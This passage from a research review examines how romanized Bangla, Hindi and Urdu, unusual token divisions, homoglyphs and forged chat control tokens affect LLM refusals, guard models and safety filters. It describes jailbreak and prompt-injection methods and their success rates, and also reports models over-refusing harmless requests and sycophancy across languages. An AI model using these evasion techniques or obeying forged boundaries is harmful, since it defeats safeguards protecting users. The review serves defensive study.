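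Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, also draw on XSafety and print prompts of both kinds. They expect the model to help with one that asks how to talk calmly with a friend whose negativity affects the writer's mental health. They label another unsafe, although it reasonably asks what safeguards the model has against prompt leaking. A model that calls such prompts safe is not making a dangerous mistake. The rise from 47.0% to 63.4% is more reliable than either figure alone, because any mislabelled prompts are the same in both scripts.

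### When models understand less

*BanglaShield* also gives the share of harmful and severe prompts with which each model complied. This is close to the usual attack success rate.

| Model | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% |
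| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Average | 35.8% | 34.0% |

By this measure, romanization makes the models slightly safer on average, even though four of the six got worse. Average compliance falls only because Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, complied a little over half as often as before. Their refusals did not improve. On severe prompts, Command A+'s share of appropriate answers fell from 83.2% to 71.9%, so it refused less, helped less and deflected more. On offensive prompts, where a useful reply is appropriate, its share of appropriate answers fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, and TigerLLM's fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. The researchers conclude that these two models fail to understand the text. Among the other four, average compliance rose from 35.8% to 41.1%.

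The compliance rates overstate how often models complied. In Bangla script, models gave appropriate answers to about 78% of the harmful and severe prompts and complied with about 36%, so at least 14% of answers were counted as both appropriate and compliant. The first two judges agreed about compliance in only 48.2% of cases, partly because they treated partial answers and redirections differently. A stricter count found material or direct help in 5% to 22% of answers. Rises of three or four points, like those for Gemma and Llama, are therefore weak evidence. GPT-4.1 mini's rise of almost nine points is stronger evidence, especially since its appropriate answers to severe prompts also fell, from 68.3% to 51.9%.

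### Guard models on romanized Bangla

The team ran three guard models on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 is a general guard, PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and IndicGuard covers ten Indian languages.

| Guard | Unsafe missed, Bangla script | Unsafe missed, romanized | Unsafe missed, mixed | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, romanized | Safe flagged, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
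| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 60.1% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 35.2% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 32.3% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 9.9% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was romanized. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer, but mainly because it flagged more prompts of both kinds, with increases of 5.5 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 18.8 points for safe ones. Most of the safe prompts are complaints about products, and it must have flagged at least 16 of those. It was also no better at catching severe prompts in Latin letters, flagging 63.1% of them compared with 63.5% in Bangla script.

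Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and IndicGuard are all worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script, and Llama Guard 3 is the weakest in both. The difference between the percentage of unsafe prompts flagged and the percentage of safe prompts flagged falls from 42 points to 28 for Llama Guard 3, from 65 to 34 for PolyGuard, and from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard.

Llama Guard 3 is the strictest filter for romanized text because it flags prompts more readily. If a service refused every prompt its guard flagged, the six models' average compliance on romanized prompts would fall from 34.0% to 19.3% with Llama Guard 3 and to about 22.5% with either of the other two guards. In Bangla script, IndicGuard would lower compliance the most, from 35.8% to 16.5%, but it would also block 63.1% of the offensive prompts, most of which deserve an answer. Using each model's own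 labels as a filter would lower compliance by only about five percentage points in any form.

### A small classifier with a high score

*BanglaShield* also trained its own guard. It started from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter model for Indian languages that had already seen transliterated text in pretraining, and trained it on 7,172 prompts, each in all three forms. The guard labelled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in any form. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives the four labels equal weight, was 87.8 in Bangla script, 84.4 on romanized text and 88.3 on mixed text. The best of the six general models scored between 41.6 and 43.9.

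However, a classifier could separate safe from unsafe prompts for 62% of the test set just by recognizing where each prompt came from. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 began as negative product reviews, which a program turned into customer questions using a fixed template for each type of complaint. The training set contains many more reviews in the same templates. No unsafe prompt comes from the reviews, and three of the five safety collections contribute no safe prompts to the test set.

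The classifier labelled all the reviews correctly in all three forms. It was right on 78.3% of Bangla-script prompts from LinguaSafe, the larger of the two sources that include both safe and unsafe items. Without the reviews, its overall accuracy in Bangla script falls from 88.9% to about 85%, while the average for the six general models falls from 48.5% to about 28%. The classifier has therefore learned more than the review templates. But unlike the general models, it was trained on labels produced by the same rules as the test labels, so part of its advantage may come from having learned how each collection's categories map to the four levels.

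The reviews have a larger effect on the false alarm rate. The published scores imply that the classifier flagged about 17 of the safe prompts in Bangla script, or 2.4%. Since it made no mistakes on reviews, all 17 must be among the other 122 safe prompts, where the rate is about 14%. This higher rate is a better guide to how the classifier would treat ordinary questions, although 122 prompts is a small sample.

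The team also trained versions of the classifier on one form at a time. The table gives their macro-F1.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on romanized | Tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

This comparison depends less on the reviews, because every version used the same prompts and only the written form changed. Training in one script carried over poorly to the other, as the coverage hypothesis predicts, at least for a small classifier. Training on Bangla script worked fairly well on mixed prompts because those are still mostly in Bangla script. The 84.4 on romanized text is probably optimistic, because one transliteration model produced all the romanized prompts for both training and testing, which left out the different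 ways people spell the same word.

### A fall in attacks on harmless tasks

Hassan and Hossain also tested romanized Bangla, and attacks on one model, TigerLLM, succeeded less often. It answered 56.2% of harmful prompts in Bangla script and 37.5% in Latin letters, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. There were only 16 harmful and 15 harmless prompts in each script. The fall in successful attacks, from nine to six, could easily be chance. The rise in refusals, from two to nine, is less likely to be, and it suggests that the model became less willing or able to answer romanized prompts, harmful or not.

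Results from the study's other models can't show the direction of the effect, because those models appeared to answer nearly every harmful prompt in every form. Claude Opus 4.8's recorded attack success rate was 93.8% in both scripts, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers limited its answers to 128 tokens and used software to search them for refusal phrases, so the limit may have cut off refusals before the software could detect them.

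Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran a far larger test, with 12 models and 45,216 prompts. In the part that compares scripts, the models had to reply in JSON with a decision to comply, refuse or abstain, followed by a short justification. The average jailbreak success rate over the 12 languages fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in mixed text. Mixed text has some lines in native script and others in Latin letters; the term doesn't refer to mixing languages.

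| Language | Native script | Romanized | Mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla | 0.767 | 0.410 | 0.566 |
| Hindi | 0.750 | 0.394 | 0.505 |
| Urdu | 0.800 | 0.369 | 0.364 |

The tasks behind these prompts are harmless. Each prompt combines a Wikipedia passage with a pressure tactic that attackers use, such as an instruction to play a role or to produce a certain format no matter what. The researchers count a jailbreak as successful if the model decides to comply. In one printed example, the passage is two Odia sentences about how a door closes an entrance and protects a house. The model complied, with the incorrect justification that the text provides geographical and population details. This reply counts as a jailbreak even though it is harmless.

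A lower rate on such prompts may therefore mean that models refused more harmless requests. Other results in the study make this plausible. Without any attack, the models refused about half of the harmless prompts when they had to reply in JSON, but almost none when they could answer freely. With free answers, "jailbreak success" on the attacked prompts was between 93% and 100%. Human reviewers of 100 answers found that over-refusal was the main problem. Some refusals seemed to come more from confusion than caution, because they wrongly claimed that the user had provided no text.

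Comparing native and romanized versions of the harmful requests would help to show whether a model is being cautious or has misunderstood the request, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report results by script only for the harmless tasks under attack. They mention one dangerous request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in Latin letters, which is not enough to show that romanization makes models safer.

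The size of the fall is also uncertain. Replies that break the required format count as abstentions, so romanized text could lower the success rate by causing more badly formed replies. Some of the published rates also conflict. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, has a jailbreak success rate of 95.9% and an abstention rate of 84.9%, which cannot both be shares of the same prompts. Llama 3.3 70B has a success rate of 97.8% in one table and 45% in another.

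### Weak links to tokenization

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggest that fragmentation helps explain the fall. They calculated how strongly the change in jailbreak success was related to various properties of the text.

| Property that changes when text is romanized | Correlation with the change in jailbreak success |
|---|---|
| Share of Latin letters | +0.31 |
| Bytes per character | −0.32 |
| Tokens per character | +0.09 |

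A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The researchers define the change as the romanized rate minus the native rate, so a positive correlation means the fall was generally smaller where the share of Latin letters rose more. If Latin letters caused the fall in a simple way, it should have been larger there.

The figure for bytes per character largely measures the share of Latin letters again, because those letters take fewer bytes than letters in these languages' own scripts. Tokens per character measures fragmentation directly, and its correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

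Differences between models are much larger. Romanization lowered the success rate by 0.636 for Gemma 2 and 0.591 for Cohere's Command A, but by only 0.092 for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Qwen 1.5 and Sarvam 1. All of the models received the same text, so the text alone cannot explain these differences.

### Missed distress in Roman Urdu

Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, studied whether models notice that a message may need a safety response. They wrote 400 messages with the help of software, divided equally among passive suicidal ideation (the person seems not to want to live but mentions no plan), other psychological distress, threats, and coercion or manipulation. Each message has versions in English, in Roman Urdu, and in Roman Urdu with some English words. A message about stress, for instance, begins "Mujh par daali gayi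 expectations" ("the expectations placed on me"). Three bilingual speakers reviewed all the messages.

Seven models answered yes or no when asked whether each message contained a risk. The table gives the share of the 100 messages about passive suicidal ideation that each model recognized.

| Model | English | Roman Urdu | Roman Urdu with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 86% | 78% |
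| GPT-4o | 96% | 91% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 97% | 88% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 53% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 77% | 59% |

On average, the models missed the distress in 7% of the messages in English, 19% in Roman Urdu and 33% in Roman Urdu mixed with English. Every model did worse on the mixed version than on plain Roman Urdu. The cause is unclear, but the mixed messages sometimes use different phrases from the unmixed ones, so they may express the distress less directly.

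Almost all of the decline is in this category. In the other three categories, the models on average recognized about 44% of the messages in English, 42% in Roman Urdu and 43% in the mixed form. Some of those messages, such as "A person presents disagreement as unnecessary drama," are so mild that "no" may be a fair answer. The researchers' statement that models consistently do best in English is too strong, since three of the seven recognized slightly more messages overall in Roman Urdu than in English.

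The study has no harmless messages, so a high score may mean that a model recognizes harmful messages or only that it answers "yes" too often. The study also doesn't include Urdu in its usual script. Like Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of mixed prompts with English ones, it cannot separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the language.

### Steadier labels for Roman Urdu posts

Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) included native-script Urdu in *Unseen Harm* and found a pattern that seems to favour Latin letters. Five models each labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled their own translations. The label changed for between 15.9% of posts (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 31.6% (Qwen2.5 7B). The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts as normal in the original but hateful or offensive in translation.

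For every model, labels changed least often in two collections, one of Roman Urdu and one of Roman Urdu mixed with English. But these two differ from the three native-script collections in their posts, topics, writers and original labels, and researchers built the mixed collection to study emotion. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and say Roman Urdu may share more words and tokens with English.

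A stable label can also be wrong, since a model that called every Roman Urdu post normal before and after translation would miss all the hate speech. Label stability also depends on the quality of the translation. In a check on 125 posts with three of the models, labels changed for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts when Google Translate produced the English, and for 19.2% to 24.8% when the open translation model NLLB-200 did. Posts that already contain English words may have steadier labels simply because a translator has less to change.

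### Why the results point in different directions

The table lists the main results. Only the studies of Bangla and of the 12 languages compare the same prompts in native and Latin script.

| Study | Measure | Change with romanization |
|---|---|---|
| *BanglaShield* | Unsafe prompts labelled safe | 47.0% to 63.4% |
| *BanglaShield* | Harmful or severe prompts with which models complied | 35.8% to 34.0% |
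| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Harmless tasks, under attack, that models agreed to do | 75.5% to 41.6% |
| Jamil and Rafi | Suicidal ideation missed | 7% in English, 19% in Roman Urdu |
| Kara-Isitt and colleagues | Labels that change after translation into English | Lower for Roman Urdu, but with different posts |

One model can look safer or less safe depending on how researchers treat confused answers. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,153 messages that people sent to an Indian maternal health service in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. More than four fifths of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too unclear to tell. The table gives the four best models' average results on real emergencies.

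| Model's label for an emergency | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Too unclear to tell | 11.9% | 19.4% |

The share of emergencies that models recognized barely changed. They wrongly dismissed a smaller share, but only because they labeled more messages "too unclear", so the drop is not evidence of better safety. Among messages that were not emergencies, the share labeled "too unclear" rose from 12.8% to 25.2%, so many people with ordinary questions would not get a useful response.

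The messages in the two scripts came from different people, but Khullar and colleagues also translated 453 health prompts into both scripts with the same content. The models' overall scores averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. When GPT-4o converted the real romanized messages back to native script, Qwen3's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost equal to its 78.2 on messages originally in native script. Much of the difference in scores therefore came from the script rather than the subject of the messages. A similar conversion step greatly increased GPT-4's refusals in Al Ghanim and colleagues' Arabic test.

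Comprehension also helps explain why the models in *BanglaShield* differed. The two that apparently could not understand romanized Bangla gave fewer harmful answers, while the four that could gave somewhat more. This is the best evidence here that romanization weakens safety in models that understand the text, though it comes from one language and an unreliable measure of compliance. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's results don't contradict it, because agreeing to summarize an encyclopedia article is not a safety failure.

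The effect of romanization also depends on the starting rate. Confusion tends to push a very high rate down and a very low one up, whatever the rate measures. Jailbreak success in the 12-language test started at 75.5%, so it had more room to fall than to rise. In the Bangla study, romanization lowered the rate of appropriate answers most on prompts from MultiJail, from 83.3% to 64.0%. On prompts written by researchers from Bangladeshi court records and news reports, the rate was only 53.9% in Bangla script and barely changed with romanization (53.1%). A small effect of romanization can therefore mean that a model was already unsafe in native script.

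The romanized text differs from study to study. Hassan and Hossain used rules that drop many vowels, producing *akrmn* for a word that Bangla speakers would more often type as *akromon* ("attack"), and *prmpt* for "prompt". The language model used for the *BanglaShield* prompts keeps the vowels and spells more regularly than most people do. One real message to the health service asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". It drops some vowels, keeps others and spells the Hindi word for "what" in two ways. GPT-4o identified this as a general question but still labelled it too unclear to tell. Neither automatic method reproduces this variation, so the paired tests may make models' treatment of people who normally write this way look better or worse than it is.

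## The same text divided into different tokens

Romanizing a sentence changes its letters, its tokens and how closely it resembles the model's training text, so the tests on Bangla, Hindi and Urdu can't show how much the tokens matter. Researchers can isolate the effect of the tokens by keeping every letter the same and changing only how the text is divided into tokens.

### Seven ways to divide one word

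The toy vocabulary built earlier from words such as "new" and "renew" contains single letters and four longer tokens, *ne*, *new*, *re* and *renew*. These can spell "renew" in seven ways.

| Division | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| renew | 1 |
| re · new | 2 |
| re · ne · w | 3 |
| r · e · new | 3 |
| re · n · e · w | 4 |
| r · e · ne · w | 4 |
| r · e · n · e · w | 5 |

The first division is the canonical one. The other six are non-canonical, meaning the vocabulary allows them but the tokenizer never produces them. The number of divisions grows quickly with the length of the text. Ten words with seven divisions each can be divided in about 282 million ways.

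Real tokenizers have the same property. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into *p* and *enguin*, although its vocabulary also allows *peng* and *uin*. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that dividing a harmful request into tokens other than the tokenizer's own can weaken a model's refusals, even though the text does not change.

### Why the meaning can survive when the refusal does not

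A non-canonical division can be dangerous only if the model still understands the text. Geh and colleagues tested this with 15 ordinary multiple-choice questions and three small open models, using 128 random divisions at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, so the models kept much of the meaning when the change was small.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on 20 benchmarks. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

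| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages overstate the weaker models' performance, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On one set of school science questions with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing would have given it 25% accuracy. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%.

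Geh and colleagues explain the weakened refusals with what is in effect a version of the coverage hypothesis in which language, script and spelling stay fixed. Pretraining uses enough data for a model to learn how tokens relate to each other, so the model can work out a word from unusual pieces. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into *diction* and *aries*, so a model that learns some spelling can connect the two words. Safety training uses much less data, almost all of it canonically tokenized, so it may teach the model to refuse only when a request is tokenized in roughly the same way.

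The explanation is plausible, but Geh and colleagues did not test it by training a model on more varied safety data. Zheng and colleagues' results also complicate it. Before fine-tuning, the models they tested could recognize oddly divided words but answered in garbled text, with spellings such as "haviin". The models became able to answer fluently during supervised fine-tuning, which also uses text divided into the standard tokens.

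When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model, 78.6% of the words in its answers to prompts divided into unusual tokens were common English words. Without the markers that separate a user's request from the model's answer, the figure was 7.0%. They conclude that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer fluently whatever the request looks like, instead of imitating the request's apparent mistakes.

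The small amount of fine-tuning data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Models' ability to answer fluently carries over from the canonical tokenization to others, but refusal seems to carry over less well. Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusals, so it is unclear why the two differ.

### Rare scripts and misspellings

These results don't directly apply to rare scripts, even though rare scripts also reach the model as many short tokens. The experiments divided familiar English words into unfamiliar pieces. A Santali sentence in Ol Chiki letters arrives in its canonical division, however long that is, and Santali words were divided the same way whenever they appeared in the model's training text. The model may have difficulty with them because they appeared so rarely.

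Misspellings are a closer comparison. If someone types "renwe" for "renew", the toy tokenizer produces *re*, *n*, *w* and *e* instead of a single token. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other correct but oddly divided, and asked it to pick the misspelled one. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, and the version without fine-tuning 48.2% of the time, which is about as often as guessing would. Yet both could repeat the correct form of an oddly divided word over 90% of the time.

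Llama therefore processes an odd division much like a spelling mistake. This makes it more likely that misspellings can weaken refusals in a similar way, but the test contained no harmful requests. Models may also handle ordinary misspellings better than divisions they have never seen, because such misspellings are common in pretraining text and some probably occur in safety data.

Evidence on rare scripts themselves is mostly correlational. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one answer that agreed with a biased or harmful premise and another that disagreed or refused, then checked which answer the model gave a higher probability per token.

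The models preferred the agreeing answer in 20.5% to 37.3% of cases in high-resource languages and 35.2% to 57.2% in five languages with very little training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, the rate rose with the number of tokens per word.

Shah and colleagues describe part of this as causal evidence. Sarvam-M, whose tokenizer handles Indian scripts efficiently, preferred the agreeing answer in 19.5% of cases in lower-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil, but in 56.8% in the five rarest languages. However, its developers also trained it on more Indian text, so the effect of the tokenizer can't be separated from the effect of the data. The count of tokens per word is also misleading for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, because the researchers treated anything between two spaces as a word, and these languages are normally written without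 spaces between words.

Confusion could also explain much of the rise, since random choices would push a low rate towards 50%. The increase was about as large on neutral topics as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 percentage points for Qwen), as one would expect if the models had trouble with the languages in general. For dangerous prompts in languages like Khmer and Lao, some models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time. Random choice wouldn't produce a rate that high, though a preference for certain wording might.

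Other studies don't settle the question. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that two tokenizers covered every character in its prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and concludes that script coverage does not cause the differences in safety between languages. But these tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chatbots in the study, and a tokenizer can cover every character in a script while still splitting words into many pieces. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers Twi, Hausa and Swahili, the researchers suspect that severe fragmentation distorted their measurements inside the models, but they did not measure its effect on refusals.

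Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found almost no correlation between fragmentation and attack success. A better test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers, give them the same safety training, and compare their refusals in a rare script.

### Re-tokenizing the input

The simplest defence against non-canonical divisions is to turn the input back into text and tokenize it again. Most hosted services already do the equivalent. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing attacks, notes that they usually accept only text and tokenize it themselves. The model therefore receives the canonical division, even if the user intended another.

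Some customers need to send tokens directly, for example for fine-tuning, and re-tokenizing can change those tokens. Gemma 2 has two different tokens for the letter *q*, and Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens in its vocabulary that decode to the same text. Llama 3 has 309,862 such pairs. Once software converts these tokens to text, it can't always recover which one the customer used.

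Re-tokenizing doesn't protect a model that people download and run themselves, because they control the tokens. They can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, as the Cohere Labs volunteers did with Tiny Aya, so unusual divisions probably add little danger. Re-tokenizing also doesn't protect against rare scripts or misspellings, because their divisions are already canonical.

### Training on varied divisions

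Another approach is to train the model on many divisions of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* by pretraining a very small model with 50 million parameters and fine-tuning existing models, including a Llama with one billion parameters. They also put randomly divided examples into the prompt of an eight-billion-parameter Llama without changing its weights.

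Most of the tests used a word game with questions such as which of four words is the shortest or contains the most *b*s. For fine-tuning, the team divided each of 10,000 questions at random in ten ways. Their most effective methods gave all divisions with the same number of extra splits an equal chance of being chosen. An older method, which repeatedly cuts tokens in two, favours some divisions and cannot produce others.

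After ordinary fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Llama answered 94.0% of the questions correctly in canonical form and about 64% when they were divided into tokens at random. When the researchers searched for the division that would mislead the model most, accuracy fell to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on varied divisions removed almost all of the loss from random divisions and kept worst-case accuracy at 69.6%. Accuracy on canonical text stayed about the same, and the trained model needs no more computation to run.

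Putting ten varied examples in the prompt helped less. On the word game, the larger Llama scored 83.9% on canonically divided questions and 70.3% on randomly divided ones, and the examples raised the latter score to about 81%. On six more general benchmarks, random division alone lowered scores by only 2 to 7 points, and the examples recovered part of that loss. The word game's questions are about letters, so its results probably overstate how much odd divisions matter in normal use.

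Pretraining on varied divisions had a clearer drawback. It raised the small model's perplexity on canonically divided text from 29.8 to 53.1, though it lowered perplexity on text with random extra splits from 474.7 to 30.3. Part of the increase arose because the model also learned to produce odd divisions itself. Steger and colleagues suggest avoiding this in fine-tuning by varying only how the input is divided.

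On TokSuite, a test of unusual writing, the same small model's overall accuracy on canonical text fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%, but the results varied by kind of writing.

| Kind of writing | Ordinary pretraining | Varied divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Historical spelling | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Colloquial variants | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Contractions | 58.5% | 41.5% |

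Judging by the percentages, each set had only about 40 questions, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Still, the results give no reason to assume that training on unusual token divisions will help a model with every kind of informal text.

Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, not refusals. Developers could use the same method in safety training by dividing each harmful request into tokens in many ways and pairing every version with a normal refusal. To avoid over-refusal, they would also need to divide harmless requests in many ways and pair them with normal answers.

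### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for text that produces unusually short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this approach to catch requests disguised with codes and ciphers, which a guard model may not recognize but the main model can sometimes read. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but very few for coded text, so the filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

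Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, collected about 20,000 English prompts and applied five standard encodings to each. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, and it separated normal from encoded prompts with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy. Filtering prompts this way adds almost no computation, since the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

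But all the normal prompts were in English, and the method does much worse when Chinese and Arabic are included. One passage from the study helps show why. It has 613 characters and takes 128 tokens on GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 294 after a simple cipher. Arimbur and colleagues measured how many more tokens the same tokenizer needs for translations into Indian languages. The last three rows below apply their ratios to this passage, assuming for simplicity that each translation also has 613 characters.

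| Version | Tokens | Characters per token | Flagged below 2.92? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 128 | 4.79 | No |
| English in cipher | 294 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Hindi in Devanagari | about 201 | 3.05 | No |
| Odia | about 641 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Santali in Ol Chiki | about 1,756 | 0.35 | Yes |

The ordinary Odia and Santali text looks more suspicious than the enciphered text, and the Hindi text only just passes. Chinese has a further problem because each character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. The greeting 你好吗 ("how are you?") has three characters, so it would pass only if the tokenizer had a single token for the whole phrase. Arabizi might also trigger the filter, since it puts digits inside words much as one of the five encodings does, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not test it.

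They propose a second check with GPT-2's older tokenizer, which splits the Chinese greeting into six tokens. Each token, when converted back separately, gives at least one meaningless character, so the result has at least six characters instead of three. For ordinary Latin text, the result is as long as the original. A service can use this difference to recognize other scripts and exempt them from the threshold.

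The exemption would protect most honest writers of those scripts, but the filter would no longer catch disguised text in them. Zychlinski and Kainan set such text aside because they know of no firm evidence that these attacks work. The filter could still flag text from people who mix scripts. It examines a few tokens at a time to find short coded passages inside normal messages, so an Odia name in an English sentence could fall below the threshold unless the service also applies the second check to each small piece.

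### Forged control tokens

Tokenizers also create a security problem unrelated to language. A chat reaches the model as one sequence, in which special control tokens mark where the system's instructions end, where the user's turn begins and which part came from a software tool. Each control token has a written name. If someone types that name into a message, or hides it in a document the model will read, the tokenizer may convert it into the real control token. The model then receives a boundary marker that the service did not insert.

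This attack can work even when a system accepts only text. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) checked 256 widely downloaded tokenizers for open chat models and could forge control tokens on all of them. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat the names of control tokens as ordinary text. This setting left 56.6% of the tokenizers open to forgery because it covers only tokens that the developer has labelled "special", and many developers had not labelled the tokens that mark tool calls and reasoning.

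The researchers solve this by removing the control tokens' written names from the tokenizer. The service's own software inserts the tokens by number, so no text in a message can produce them. Of the 16,415 altered versions of the names they tested, 27.3% produced a real control token with standard tokenization, 5.1% with the usual setting, and none with the new method.

The change barely affected average accuracy on three ordinary tasks, which fell from 89.1% to 88.9%. It also helped models handle text that legitimately contains the names, such as a programmer's log file. Accuracy on these tasks rose from 8.5% to 59.9%, while filters that delete or replace the names reached at most 24.1%.

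However, removing the real control tokens does not always stop the attack. In the table, an attack succeeds if the model obeys an instruction hidden in the user's data to print a harmless code, so the rates do not measure harmful answers. They are averages over five models, except the tool-result rates, which are averages over two.

| What the attacker forges | Standard tokenization | Without written names |
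|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain instruction) | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| A new user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| A system instruction | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| A tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For user turns, text that only looked like a boundary was nearly as effective as a real one. Forged system instructions worked more often after the change, apparently because the same text now stayed inside the user's turn, where the model still accepted requests. Qwen3.8 accounted for nearly all the improvement for tool results.

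The method helped more on some models when the system's instructions also included a warning to treat the user's message only as data. With that warning alone, forged user turns succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 99.0% on Ministral 3 8B. Removing the written names as well lowered these rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. On GPT-OSS 20B, nearly every forged turn succeeded with or without either defence.

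## Look-alike letters and altered Chinese characters

Re-tokenizing a message undoes an unusual division into tokens, but not a change to the characters themselves. Someone can replace a letter with one that looks the same, so a person notices nothing but the model receives different text. People writing in Chinese can also split a character into its visible parts. Readers notice the change but can usually still read the text.

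### Code points and glyphs

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, its code point. A glyph is the shape a font draws for a character. Latin a has the code point U+0061 and Cyrillic а has U+0430, but most fonts draw the same glyph for both. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs, or "confusables" in Unicode's terms.

Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same, but in UTF-8 the first is one byte and the second is two. A tokenizer works from the encoded text, so "passport" with one Cyrillic letter no longer matches the token for the ordinary word and splits into other pieces. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied such changes as attacks on language software in *Bad Characters* (2022).

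People also use homoglyphs without meaning to deceive. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes social media users who write words in decorative letters. A person would count 8 items in one short sentence with such letters and emojis, but three programs for linguists counted between 9 and 13.

### How the damage grows with each letter

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured how homoglyphs affect a detector of AI-written text based on the small language model RoBERTa. The detector is a classifier trained on labelled text, like many safety filters, though it is not a safety filter itself. Creanga and Dinu replaced a growing share of the characters in AI-written English texts of about 300 characters with homoglyphs.

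| Share of characters replaced | Average number replaced | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

Nearly all of the effect appears by 15%. The detector still flagged 59% of the texts with 89 letters replaced, but this may not mean it could read them, because it tends to label text as AI-written. At its usual threshold, it also flagged 76.3% of scientific abstracts written by people. A safety filter that tends to label text as safe might miss more. The test covers one detector and one language, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

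### Chinese characters in pieces

Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are also characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of altering such characters. The table shows both applied to 加油, a common phrase of encouragement.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 加油 |
| Decomposition | 力口油 |
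| Cross-script substitution | カロ油 |

The last row uses the Japanese letters *ka* and *ro*, which look like the two Chinese parts.

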